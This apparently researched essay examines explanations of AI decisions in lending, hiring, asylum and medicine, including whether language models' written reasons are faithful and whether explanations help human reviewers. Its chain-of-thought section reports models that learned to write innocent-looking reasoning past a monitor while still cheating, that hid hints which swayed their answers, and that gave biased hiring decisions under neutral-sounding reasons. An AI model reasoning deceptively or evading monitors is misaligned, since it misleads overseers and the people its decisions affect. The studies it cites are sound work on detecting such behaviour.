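A lender can save computing time by testing a random sample. If 300 randomly chosen files that match a rule all lead to refusal, the lender can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of matching files are exceptions. This is useful evidence for an auditor, but a particular applicant may still be an exception.

### Explanation cards

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes that institutions attach instructions to each explanation, stating which conclusions can safely be drawn from it. An applicant who is told what to change may assume that a bigger change would also be enough, and that the advice will still hold when she is two years older. If the model is complex, either assumption may be wrong.

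Their example of a loan card uses a decision tree trained on German credit data. The card's advice to an applicant without savings is to save 100 marks. The advice holds for any larger amount, as long as he does not open a checking account. His housing and any other credits make no difference, but a new job or another dependant might. For our lender's scorecard, the equivalent advice would be that a debt ratio of 40 per cent or less is enough as long as the applicant has been in her job for at least two years. With this advice, the borrower in the earlier example, who changed jobs to earn more and so lost the loan, would have known the risk.

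Their second card is for a doctor who uses SHAP to check a prediction of heart disease. In one example, the Shapley values for age rose with age among similar patients, although the model would have predicted a lower risk if the patient were older. The contributions of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, can also depend on age. The card therefore plots how much the prediction changes when the program varies the patient's age. If the results differ widely among similar patients, the doctor knows not to read the Shapley values as the effect of getting older.

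Cards turn a vague explanation into claims that others can test, though the institution still has an interest in the answer. If even one applicant follows the advice, stays within the stated range and still gets a refusal from the same model, the card is wrong. The main uncertainty is whether people will understand the cards, which the researchers have not yet tested on users. An institution may also find that its advice holds only within a tiny range, in which case the card would at least show that the advice is nearly worthless.

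### Finding faults before anyone relies on the model

Explanations that are too unreliable for a refusal letter can still help developers. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94 per cent of new examples correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" came from the message headers, and 99 per cent of the training messages that contained it were about atheism. The program would have failed on text from anywhere else, but its accuracy score did not show this.

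A false lead does little harm here, because a developer can delete the suspicious word and run the model again. The developer still has to match the method to the question. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* describes a model trained on 20 features of pure noise. SHAP identified the features that the model used, which is what someone looking for improper influences needs. A method that measures how much each feature helps on new data correctly showed that none of them did, which is what someone deciding which data to collect needs.

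### Guarantees that a regulator could demand

For high-stakes decisions, regulators should ask for specific claims that somebody can check. The refused applicant could receive four kinds.

| Claim | Example | Models for which it is practical |
|---|---|---|
| A tested change | With a debt ratio of 40 per cent, she would have got the loan | Any model that the institution can run again |
| A range for the advice | Any lower ratio would also be enough, if she stays in her job | Exact for scorecards and small trees; usually estimated by sampling for others |
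| A sufficient reason | Late payments and high debt lead to refusal, whatever else is in the file | Scorecards and trees; some larger models at much greater cost |
| An attribution with a stated comparison | Compared with people who only just passed, late payments contributed 0.7 and debt 0.3 | Most models that use tables, sometimes as an estimate |

Institutions should keep the exact version of the model and report the error of any approximation, such as how badly a LIME explanation fits. Regulators should require tested changes in every case, because these take little work and leave little room for interpretation. They could require sufficient reasons only for decisions such as bail and benefits, and may decide that a model too complex to provide such reasons is unsuitable for those decisions.

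A lender that can offer only an attribution based on a comparison it chose would have trouble convincing a court that it had disclosed the procedure "actually applied". The strongest guarantees that an explanation is true to the model are easiest to obtain for scorecards, small trees and additive models, which people can read without explanation software.

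## Do a language model's written reasons show why it decided?

The explanation methods in the previous section are separate programs that test a black box from the outside, but a large language model can write its own reasons in fluent prose within seconds. This appeals to institutions that have to explain their decisions, and several already use such models where the stakes are high.

Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, uses two language-model tools in asylum claims. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) explains that one summarises the transcript of a claimant's interview, and the other finds and summarises policy information about countries. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 report by the campaign group Open Rights Group, states that both run on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that all asylum caseworkers have had both since April,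 and that the ministry does not tell claimants about them. The minister Alex Norris said in a parliamentary answer, *Asylum* (2026), that caseworkers cannot use the summariser to decide a claim. But it could still affect a decision by leaving out something the claimant said. The ministry withdrew 9 per cent of the summaries in its pilot because they were inaccurate or incomplete. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that 45 of the 203 summaries that the ministry checked later failed.

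The UK's Disclosure and Barring Service, which keeps the lists of people barred from working with children, now attaches an AI summary to every referral. Illingworth (2026), in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children*, reported 1,200 cases a month and found no published accuracy figure. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, cite hiring systems at LinkedIn and Indeed that process hundreds of millions of candidate profiles.

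An official can check a language model's summary of a transcript against the transcript itself. The model's written reasons for rejecting a job candidate are harder to check, because they may fit her CV and still not be why the model rejected her.

### Working notes or a cover story

A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time, and each depends on all the text before it. The model can therefore use its written reasoning as working notes. Suppose it has to decide whether 12 irregular payments put a benefit claimant over an income limit. It may be unable to add them all up at once, but it can write down a running total as it goes. If someone altered that total, the answer would probably change too. On hard tasks like this, the model relies partly on the text to reach its answer, so the text must reflect at least part of how it did so.

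When judging a CV, by contrast, a model can reach a verdict without writing anything first, so any reasons it writes need only sound right. Training may also encourage reasons that sound right but aren't accurate, because developers reward models for responses that people like or that score well, and neither requires a true account of how the model reached its answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a finding that rewarding only correct answers made written reasoning 10 to 14 points less faithful. Rewarding reasoning that looks good can be worse. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which developers trained models against a monitor that read their reasoning. The models learned to write innocent-looking text while still cheating on the task.

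A language model can give a false account of how it did even a simple sum. Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 and found that it combined a rough estimate of the total with other calculations running in parallel. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

### Planting a hint

The usual test of faithfulness is to plant a hint in the question. If the model's answer changes to match the hint, the hint influenced it, and a complete explanation would mention the hint.

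In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example questions in which the correct option was always in the same position. The models then often chose that position for new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. According to Barez and colleagues, the models' written reasoning argued in detail for the wrong answers and never mentioned the position.

Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested newer models, trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* gives the study's range as 1 to 20 per cent, so the result seems to depend heavily on which hints are counted. In one example of such an omission, a trigonometry problem came with the hint that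 the answer was 4. The model wrote out several steps leading to 4, including an invented cosine value that produced that result.

More recent results vary just as much. Young (2026) tested 12 open models and found that their faithfulness ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent and depended more on training methods than on model size. Faithfulness also varies with the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment with 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent. A buyer can therefore learn very little from a single faithfulness score quoted by a vendor.

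The test is also becoming less useful, because simple hints rarely sway the best models any more. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's 2025 safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5: "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Models can also improve on the test without becoming much more faithful in general. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded models for reasoning that let another model predict their answers. This improved detection of the influence of planted hints by 35 points, but improved predictions about ordinary variations of a question by only 2 points.

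### The same CV under two names

Hiring is a more realistic test because it doesn't require planting a strange hint. Karvonen and Marks took real CVs from IT workers and changed only the names and pronouns, so that the same person appeared Black or White, and male or female. They asked language models whether to interview each candidate, and every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

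With a simple prompt, the instructions worked and the models treated the groups almost equally. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name and location, a description of its culture from the careers page of Meta or General Motors, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Interview rates then differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points, both in commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and in open models. The models consistently favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Removing the passages about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

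None of the reasons mentioned race or sex, according to a keyword search and a review by GPT-4o. The researchers also examined Claude Sonnet 4 when it used its longer, specially trained reasoning. It favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. For 63 CVs, its decision changed with the name, and its reasoning never mentioned this.

One of those CVs described a long career in military IT. When the name on it was Tamika Williams, the model recommended an interview and said the candidate's core skills were transferable. When the name was Todd Baker, the model rejected the same CV and gave as one reason that the experience was mostly in government and the military. A manager who saw only one of these explanations would find it sensible.

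Asking for reasons could also change the decision. With Meta's description in the prompt, the commercial models showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models had to give brief reasons first, but returned when the prompt also told them to be highly selective.

Karvonen and Marks then changed the internal activity of four open models, moving the part associated with race and sex to a neutral midpoint. This brought the gaps below 2.5 points, and usually below 1, even when a CV suggested race only through the name of a college. The models' scores on a test of general knowledge fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. The change also had the side effect of raising one model's overall acceptance rate in realistic conditions from 53.5 to 67 per cent, a larger shift than closing a 12-point gap would need.

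### Correcting a pattern without explaining a case

The employer in this example could show that it had nearly closed the gap but still be unable to explain any single rejection. Suppose a model selects 40 per cent of men for interview, and 50 per cent of women with identical CVs. Out of 1,000 men, about 100 more would have got an interview under a woman's name. Changing the model's internal activity protects future applicants, but it does not show whether a man rejected last month was one of those 100.

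To find out, the employer could resubmit his CV under other names, repeating the test many times because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. If the rejections mostly disappeared, he would have strong evidence that his name had mattered. He and the employer would still not know how the model got from the name to a rejection, and the written reasons would not have helped them learn either thing.

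Employers and lenders can check whether a model's written reasons leave out factors that affect its decisions, without access to its internal activity. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that suggests factors that might matter, adds each one to an application or removes it, and compares the decisions. The program reports a factor if adding or removing it clearly shifts the decisions but the model's reasoning cites it in no more than 30 per cent of those that changed. The researchers tested the program on seven models that made hiring, loan and university admission decisions.

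On loans, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when their file included a sentence linking them to a minority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the decisions that changed. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable in the first and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the second. A letter blaming the first applicant's debt would have described her finances accurately but misled her about the reason for the decision. The testing program also found effects that earlier researchers had not looked for, such as preferences about Spanish fluency and formal writing. It can only test factors that another language model suggests, so finding no effect would not rule out effects from untested factors.

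### Predicting the answer to a changed case

Researchers also judge written reasons by their counterfactual simulatability, meaning whether they help a reader predict what the model would do in a slightly different case. In an example from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), a model answers that eagles can fly and gives the reason that all birds can fly. A reader would then expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about how the model answers such questions.

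When Chen and colleagues ran this test on GPT-4, its explanations led to correct predictions only about 80 per cent of the time on questions with two possible answers. Explanations that people found more plausible did not lead to more accurate predictions. An institution that chooses a model because customers like its letters may therefore not get letters that better explain the model's decisions.

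An 80 per cent success rate doesn't show how much the explanation contributed, since a reader might have guessed most of the answers anyway. Mayne and colleagues therefore had readers make each prediction with and without the reasons, and calculated:

gain = (accuracy with reasons − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose readers who know only that a lender refused an applicant correctly predict the decision in 70 of 100 changed versions of the case. When they also see the reasons, they get 79 right. They then make 21 mistakes instead of 30, a gain of 30 per cent.

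The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 changed cases, most of them drawn from real records about subjects such as heart disease, income and employees who quit. The readers were five other language models. Every model's reasons helped the readers, with gains of 11 to 37 per cent. They helped slightly more than reasons written by a different model that had given the same answer, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. This suggests that a model's reasons contain some information about its decisions that an outsider could not supply. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a similar comparison with people as well as language models, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive.

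However, between 5 and 15 per cent of the reasons were so misleading that all five readers predicted the wrong answer. For the commercial models, the rate was about 6 to 9 per cent. If that rate held for 1,000 refused applicants who each used their letter to predict the decision in one changed case, roughly 60 to 90 would be badly misled.

In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, again choosing to kill the men, although the principle it had given was neutral between men and women. Reasons were much less helpful for moral dilemmas like this (a gain of 6 per cent) than for diagnosing diabetes (43 per cent), which is discouraging for anyone who wants to use them to check for discrimination.

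Changing the case and running the model again is usually more reliable than reading its written reasons. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated this for odd behaviour found in real conversations. In 26 of 30 attempts, for example, Google's Gemma 3 misdescribed code that picks random numbers. The code called its two inputs "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared only once in 30 attempts, so the names had caused it. A full investigation like this costs one or two dollars.

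They also gave an AI agent three tools for reading a model's internal activity, including the sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders described earlier. None of the tools helped the agent predict which changes would alter the model's behaviour. The tools often detected both the relevant concept and the behaviour, but almost never showed that one caused the other. This evidence covers only two open models, and the tools may still be useful for other purposes, but an institution with one disputed decision should start by changing the input to see whether the decision changes.

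### Incomplete or untrue?

Barez and colleagues argue that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They call it faithful only if the steps are sound, the answer depends on them, and nothing important is left out. They estimate that about a quarter of recent papers using written reasoning treat it as a way to interpret models, including 16 of 42 papers on medicine. They would keep using written reasoning for communication, but would require separate tests before anyone relied on it as an explanation.

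Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that reasoning which omits a hint may be incomplete without being untrue. A network carries out many calculations in parallel, and no short text could list them all. In the three small models they tested, the usual hint test classed at least 80 per cent of the reasoning as unfaithful. But replacing some of this supposedly unfaithful reasoning with three dots sometimes changed the answer. In one model, it did so in about 20 to 40 per cent of cases where the hint was a professor's opinion, so the text had contributed to those answers.

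Zaman and Srivastava also had the models answer each question many times. For one model, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would mention the professor rose to nearly 90 per cent. For the other two it stayed below 50 per cent, and when the hint was hidden in the formatting or in computer code, extra attempts hardly helped. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much apparent unfaithfulness comes from limited space. But an applicant gets only one letter, and a model that mentioned the hint in only 13 per cent of its attempts would still have about an 89 per cent chance of mentioning it at least once in 16.

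An explanation can be incomplete without being untrue, and people's explanations are incomplete too. How much this matters depends on what is missing. If a model weighs ten facts about an applicant's finances and mentions the three most important, the applicant loses little. If it also weighs her religion but mentions only three financial facts, every sentence of the explanation may be true and still leave out what she most needs to know.

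Some researchers argue that a model's written reasoning can be useful even when it doesn't show why the model decided as it did. A model might recognise a disease because the case resembles others in its training data, then justify the diagnosis with textbook medicine. A doctor can still check that justification and order a test. This argument is strong where someone can verify the conclusion independently, but much weaker for hiring, since no test can establish whether an applicant deserved an interview.

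The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Written reasons are useful evidence about how a model tends to behave, and researchers and auditors should not ignore them. But Mayne and colleagues measured average gains, which they warn may not give enough assurance where safety is critical, and a person affected by a decision wants to know about her own case.

### What an institution can truthfully say

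An institution can describe the text as reasons that a language model wrote for the decision, and it can vouch for anything it has checked, such as whether the stated facts match the file. It should not present the text as an account of how the model decided, or tell an applicant that her religion played no part because the reasons don't mention it. Evidence that her religion played no part has to come from tests that change the religion in her file and in many others.

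The timing of the reasons also matters. If a lender gets a yes or no and asks for reasons only after a complaint, the model writes them in a separate run. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that both answers and explanations can vary between runs, and in the hiring study, asking for reasons changed some decisions. The lender should therefore record the reasons and the exact prompt from the original run.

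The lender can test a stated reason to find out whether it is defensible. Suppose the model's stated reason for refusing a loan is the applicant's debt ratio of 42 per cent. The lender copies the file, changes only the ratio to 35 per cent, and runs each version 30 times. If refusals fall from 28 to 3, the lender can tell the applicant that lower debt would very probably have got her the loan. If they fall only to 27, it cannot say that her debt made the difference, however convincing the model's explanation is.

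Without such a test, copying the model's reasons into a refusal letter is legally risky, because the American and European rules discussed earlier require the reasons to be faithful. A lender could avoid much of the problem by using the language model only to fill in a form, then using a scorecard to make the decision and supply the reasons.

Another honest option is for an official to take over the decision. If she reads the file, has the power to disagree, and concludes that the stated facts justify a refusal, the letter can give those reasons as hers, and the applicant can dispute them on their merits. But an official who saw only Todd Baker's rejection would probably have approved it, because nothing in his file or the model's reasons would have shown her that Tamika Williams got an interview with the same CV. So the employer would still need to compare decisions across many candidates.

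## Do explanations help people make and check decisions?

Experiments give only limited support to the idea that officials checking a model's recommendations will catch more of its mistakes if they can follow the model or read its reasons. Most demands for interpretability assume this, but explanations often make people agree with a model more, even when it is wrong.

### Seeing how a model works and missing its mistakes

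In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 Americans to estimate the prices of flats with help from a model. Within each experiment, everyone saw the same flats and essentially the same predictions. Some also saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, while others weren't shown how the model worked. The model used either two or eight features.

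People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature black box, although doing so would have made them more accurate. The last flat had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it much too high because it didn't account for that unusual combination. Participants who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than those with a black box, a difference that would occur by chance only about 3 times in 1,000. A second experiment, with 750 new people and lower prices, gave the same result.

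This casts doubt on Rudin's expectation that people will combine a readable model with facts it leaves out. Every participant could see the number of bedrooms, but the visible weights seem to have distracted people from it. However, the participants were members of the public who were paid a flat fee, so a bad estimate didn't reduce their pay. The researchers also designed the misleading case by reading the weights themselves. Reading a model may therefore help an analyst looking for faults in advance more than someone deciding one case after another.

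### More agreement with right and wrong advice

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, studied 1,626 people who judged whether reviews of beers or books were favourable, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. On the beer reviews, people scored 82 per cent alone and the AI scored 84 per cent. People working with the AI scored 89 per cent when it showed how confident it was, and 88 per cent when it also highlighted the words behind its answer.

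On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could easily spot the AI's mistakes on them.

When people agree with a model more often, their average accuracy can rise even as they catch fewer of its mistakes. Suppose a model gives the right yes-or-no answer in 90 of 100 cases. Without explanations, officials accept 80 per cent of its right answers and 40 per cent of its wrong ones, so they decide 72 + 6 = 78 cases correctly. With explanations, they accept 90 per cent of the right answers and 60 per cent of the wrong ones, so they decide 81 + 4 = 85 correctly. Their accuracy rises by 7 points, though it stays below the model's own 90 per cent, and they catch only 4 of its 10 mistakes instead of 6.

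### Doctors and a biased model

In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. They gave 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants short descriptions and chest X-rays of patients who were struggling to breathe, and asked them to identify the cause. The clinicians were 73.0 per cent accurate without AI. A normal model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with explanations. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with explanations.

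The explanations were images that showed which parts of the X-ray the model had used. Some pointed to plainly irrelevant signs, such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Yet the explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost, which could easily be chance. A larger benefit is also possible, since the margin of error runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2.

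### What a hundred experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. They measured each effect as Hedges' g, which is roughly:

g = (average score of one group − average score of the other) ÷ standard deviation

People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Here g is the gap in standard deviations, which measure how much scores typically vary. Neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

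Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. When people were better, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding people reduced its performance (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people identified birds with 81 per cent accuracy, the AI with 73 per cent, and the two together with 90 per cent. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were 55 per cent accurate, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule the AI.

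This is a problem for laws that rely on human supervision. If a model is more accurate than the officials who supervise it, their corrections may make decisions less accurate on average, and the usual kinds of explanation are unlikely to change that.

### Explanations written by language models

In the most encouraging trial of written explanations, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some worked alone and others saw a diagnosis from GPT-4, either with little or no explanation, with step-by-step reasoning, or within a list of five possible diagnoses. The table compares the results with Jabbour's trial and with a study of 35 neurosurgeons reported in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*

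| Participants and AI | Change in accuracy with AI advice | Change with advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurosurgeons reading brain scans, with saliency maps | +5.2 points | +6.0 points |
| Hospital clinicians, normal model, with marked X-rays | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Hospital clinicians, biased model, with marked X-rays | −11.3 | −9.1 |
| Radiologists, GPT-4, with step-by-step reasoning | +5.0 | +12.2 |

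The radiologists' improvement may not have come entirely from the explanations. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step, and in 15 when it gave only a diagnosis, so radiologists who copied it would have scored 5 percentage points higher with the step-by-step version. Spitzer and colleagues found no significant benefit from step-by-step reasoning on cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally good or bad in every format, but this comparison left out cases where the format might have mattered most. The list of five diagnoses barely helped, and radiologists who saw it often followed the first diagnosis when it was wrong.

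References, like reasoning, can persuade doctors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer questions alone, then showed them a language model's answers with sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The model corrected far more errors than it caused, but its sources also made its mistakes more convincing. When a doctor was right and the model was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 if one did.

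The numbers are small, and the doctors judged whether the sources supported the answer, so the comparison doesn't prove that the sources caused the change. The model also appears to have done better alone. It was right on about 88 per cent of the 192 questions for which Chanda and colleagues report its accuracy by level of support.

Experiments outside medicine have had mixed results. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used law school admission questions, as Bansal and colleagues had. People who read a language model's explanations got 72.5 per cent right, compared with 48.5 per cent for those who saw only its answers. They also recovered from more of its mistakes (47.5 per cent, compared with 27.5). But *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations increased reliance without improving accuracy. People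 who saw only the predictions were already fairly good at telling which ones to trust.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers about generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Unlike in 2024, explanations were associated with larger improvements over people alone. As the worked example above shows, such an improvement can come from people following a good model's advice more often. The analysis also compared different experiments, which may have differed in ways other than whether they provided explanations.

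Written explanations now sometimes help professionals more than saliency maps did, but no study has shown that they reliably help people catch a model's mistakes.

### Loan officers doing their own work

Few of these participants were making real decisions. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang ran a field experiment at a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators made better decisions when they had both a large amount of information about applicants and machine-written explanations. The combination also reduced gender bias.

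Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment suggesting that explanations can help people choose when to overrule an algorithm. Tian Lu varied whether loan evaluators could see the main factors behind the algorithm's recommendation. Evaluators who saw these factors did not overrule it much more often, but they chose better cases to overrule, particularly when the factors seemed to contradict each other. They refused fewer good borrowers without approving many more bad ones, though overruling the algorithm too often made decisions worse.

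These results favor explanations more than most laboratory studies do. The evaluators knew the work and could check the algorithm's reasons against the applicant's file. A lender has good reason to try giving its own staff explanations, but it can't assume they would do as well with different ones.

### Why explanations can mislead

Trusting an AI model saves effort. If the model is right 95 per cent of the time and checking a file takes 20 minutes, an official who checks every file will spend nearly seven hours, on average, for each mistake she could catch. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a formal model of this problem and tests it with 181 professional recruiters. The model predicts that people will make less effort as AI improves, so a better system can produce worse joint decisions.

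People can quickly get into the habit of following AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct. When later ones were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among the least experienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced.

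People may also take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. Bansal and colleagues cite psychological research in which people were persuaded by others' explanations even when the explanations were wrong. A fluent paragraph or a list of references could have the same effect on an official who doesn't read it closely.

Too much information is another possible cause. In the flat-price experiments, the visible model with eight features led to the worst estimates. The loan evaluators did well with a lot of information, so the amount that overwhelms people probably depends on their experience and the time they have.

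### Designs that did better

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found two ways to remove the disadvantage of seeing the weights. In one experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model. In another, the researchers warned some participants that a flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Participants who got the warning corrected the model's mistakes more, and among them, those who saw the weights did about as well as those who didn't.

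An institution could easily copy both practices. A lender might ask its officers for a provisional decision before they see the model's output, and flag any file unlike those in the training data. But a first judgement is not enough by itself. The doctors in Chanda's study had all given their own answer before they saw the model's, and many still abandoned a correct one. *AI Consilium* (2026) also cites a trial in which doctors improved whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs.

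Showing people how uncertain a model is has had mixed results. Confidence scores helped Bansal's participants as much as explanations did, but had no clear effect across the experiments reviewed in 2024. A system can go further and hide the predictions it is unsure about. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that hiding them made people miss more of the cases they were supposed to detect. A hospital considering this approach would have to decide whether fewer misleading suggestions justified more missed diagnoses.

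The most promising idea is to give people reasons they can check against the case. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. Anyone answering a logic question can compare an explanation with the text, which may be why explanations helped with those questions. A loan officer can similarly check "two late payments in the past year" against the file, but she can't check "the applicant's profile resembles those of people who default", so that explanation could persuade her but wouldn't help her check the decision.

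An institution can also divide the work between people and AI. For example, the health insurer described earlier has software pay clear claims and leaves the rest to employees. *AutoAnalysis* found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task.

### Accuracy, discrimination and fair treatment

An explanation that doesn't improve accuracy might still reveal discrimination. In Chan (2026), *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants used an AI's predictions of who would default to decide on real $10,000 loans. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised women or non-White borrowers, people were more likely to overrule its most profitable recommendation. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI* reports a shift of 7.4 percentage points towards equal treatment.

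But participants whose bonus depended on repayment tended to avoid the explanations while still asking for the predictions. Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance, because the effect faded when the explanations seemed purely financial. So a lender that pays its officers by results should not let them choose whether to see evidence of discrimination. The explanations worked because they named race and gender, so an officer might see nothing wrong if a model relied on postcode instead.

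Without such a direct signal, supervisors seem to miss discrimination. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They followed the advice equally often whether or not developers had programmed the AI to be fair (EU Policy Lab, 2025). This is to be expected if each professional sees one case at a time.

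Explanations can make people feel fairly treated without improving accuracy. On the beer reviews, 70 per cent of Bansal's participants called the AI helpful when it came with explanations written by experts, compared with 57 per cent when it showed only its confidence, but their decisions were no better. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) found that people disliked counterfactual explanations unless they had received bad news, such as a refused loan.

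These studies measured what users and consumers liked, which is only a rough guide to whether a refused applicant feels respected. Feeling respected may also not be in her interest, because an applicant who is satisfied with a false explanation has less reason to appeal. Institutions therefore shouldn't treat satisfaction as proof that their explanations are good.

### What the public wants

Whether people prefer accuracy or explanation depends on the kind of decision. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) held two British citizens' juries of 18 people, each lasting five days. The juries preferred accuracy to explanation in health care, but valued explanation at least as highly as accuracy in recruitment and criminal justice.

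That fits Lazar's view that medicine is a special case, where doctors share their patients' goals and can test what works. The 36 people cannot represent a country, although they had five days to think, far longer than a survey would give them.

Anne-Marie Nussberger and colleagues surveyed 2,475 people for *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*. They valued interpretability, especially when the stakes were high or the AI was distributing something scarce, but put accuracy first when they had to choose between the two.

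Participants in at least one of the studies read in the instructions that more accurate AI is often less explainable. That is reasonable for image recognition, but on the credit data discussed earlier, the best readable model was almost as accurate as the best black box. A lender therefore can't use these surveys to justify a black box unless it has shown that a readable model would be much less accurate for its customers.

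### A trial that would settle the matter

An institution that wants to know whether explanations help its staff needs to randomise files among four arrangements: staff alone, the model alone, staff who see the model's recommendation, and staff who also see an explanation. *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking* (Su, 2025) is a registered trial that tests the first three arrangements on bank loan officers. Comparing the third with the fourth would show what the explanation adds.

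The trial should use the staff who normally do the work, with their usual files, deadlines and pay. It should also last long enough for habits to form, because people may read explanations carefully in the first week and ignore them by the third month.

Most importantly, the institution should report results separately for cases where the model is right and cases where it is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only cases in which the advice was correct, so its result cannot show whether explanations help people resist bad advice.

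Measuring whether explanations help officials catch a model's mistakes takes many cases. Suppose officials catch 40 per cent of mistakes without explanations, and the lender hopes for 50 per cent with them. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, the lender would need about 390 mistakes in each group, one with explanations and one without. If the model is wrong about 5 per cent of applicants, that means roughly 7,800 files per group, and more if each official handles many of them. The lender could plant extra mistakes to save time, but officials who see more mistakes may become more suspicious than they would be in normal work.

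The lender could test for discrimination by including pairs of files that are identical except for the applicant's name and seeing whether explanations reduce the difference in decisions. It would also have to ask refused applicants whether they understood the reasons and knew how to challenge them, and check whether those with good grounds appealed.
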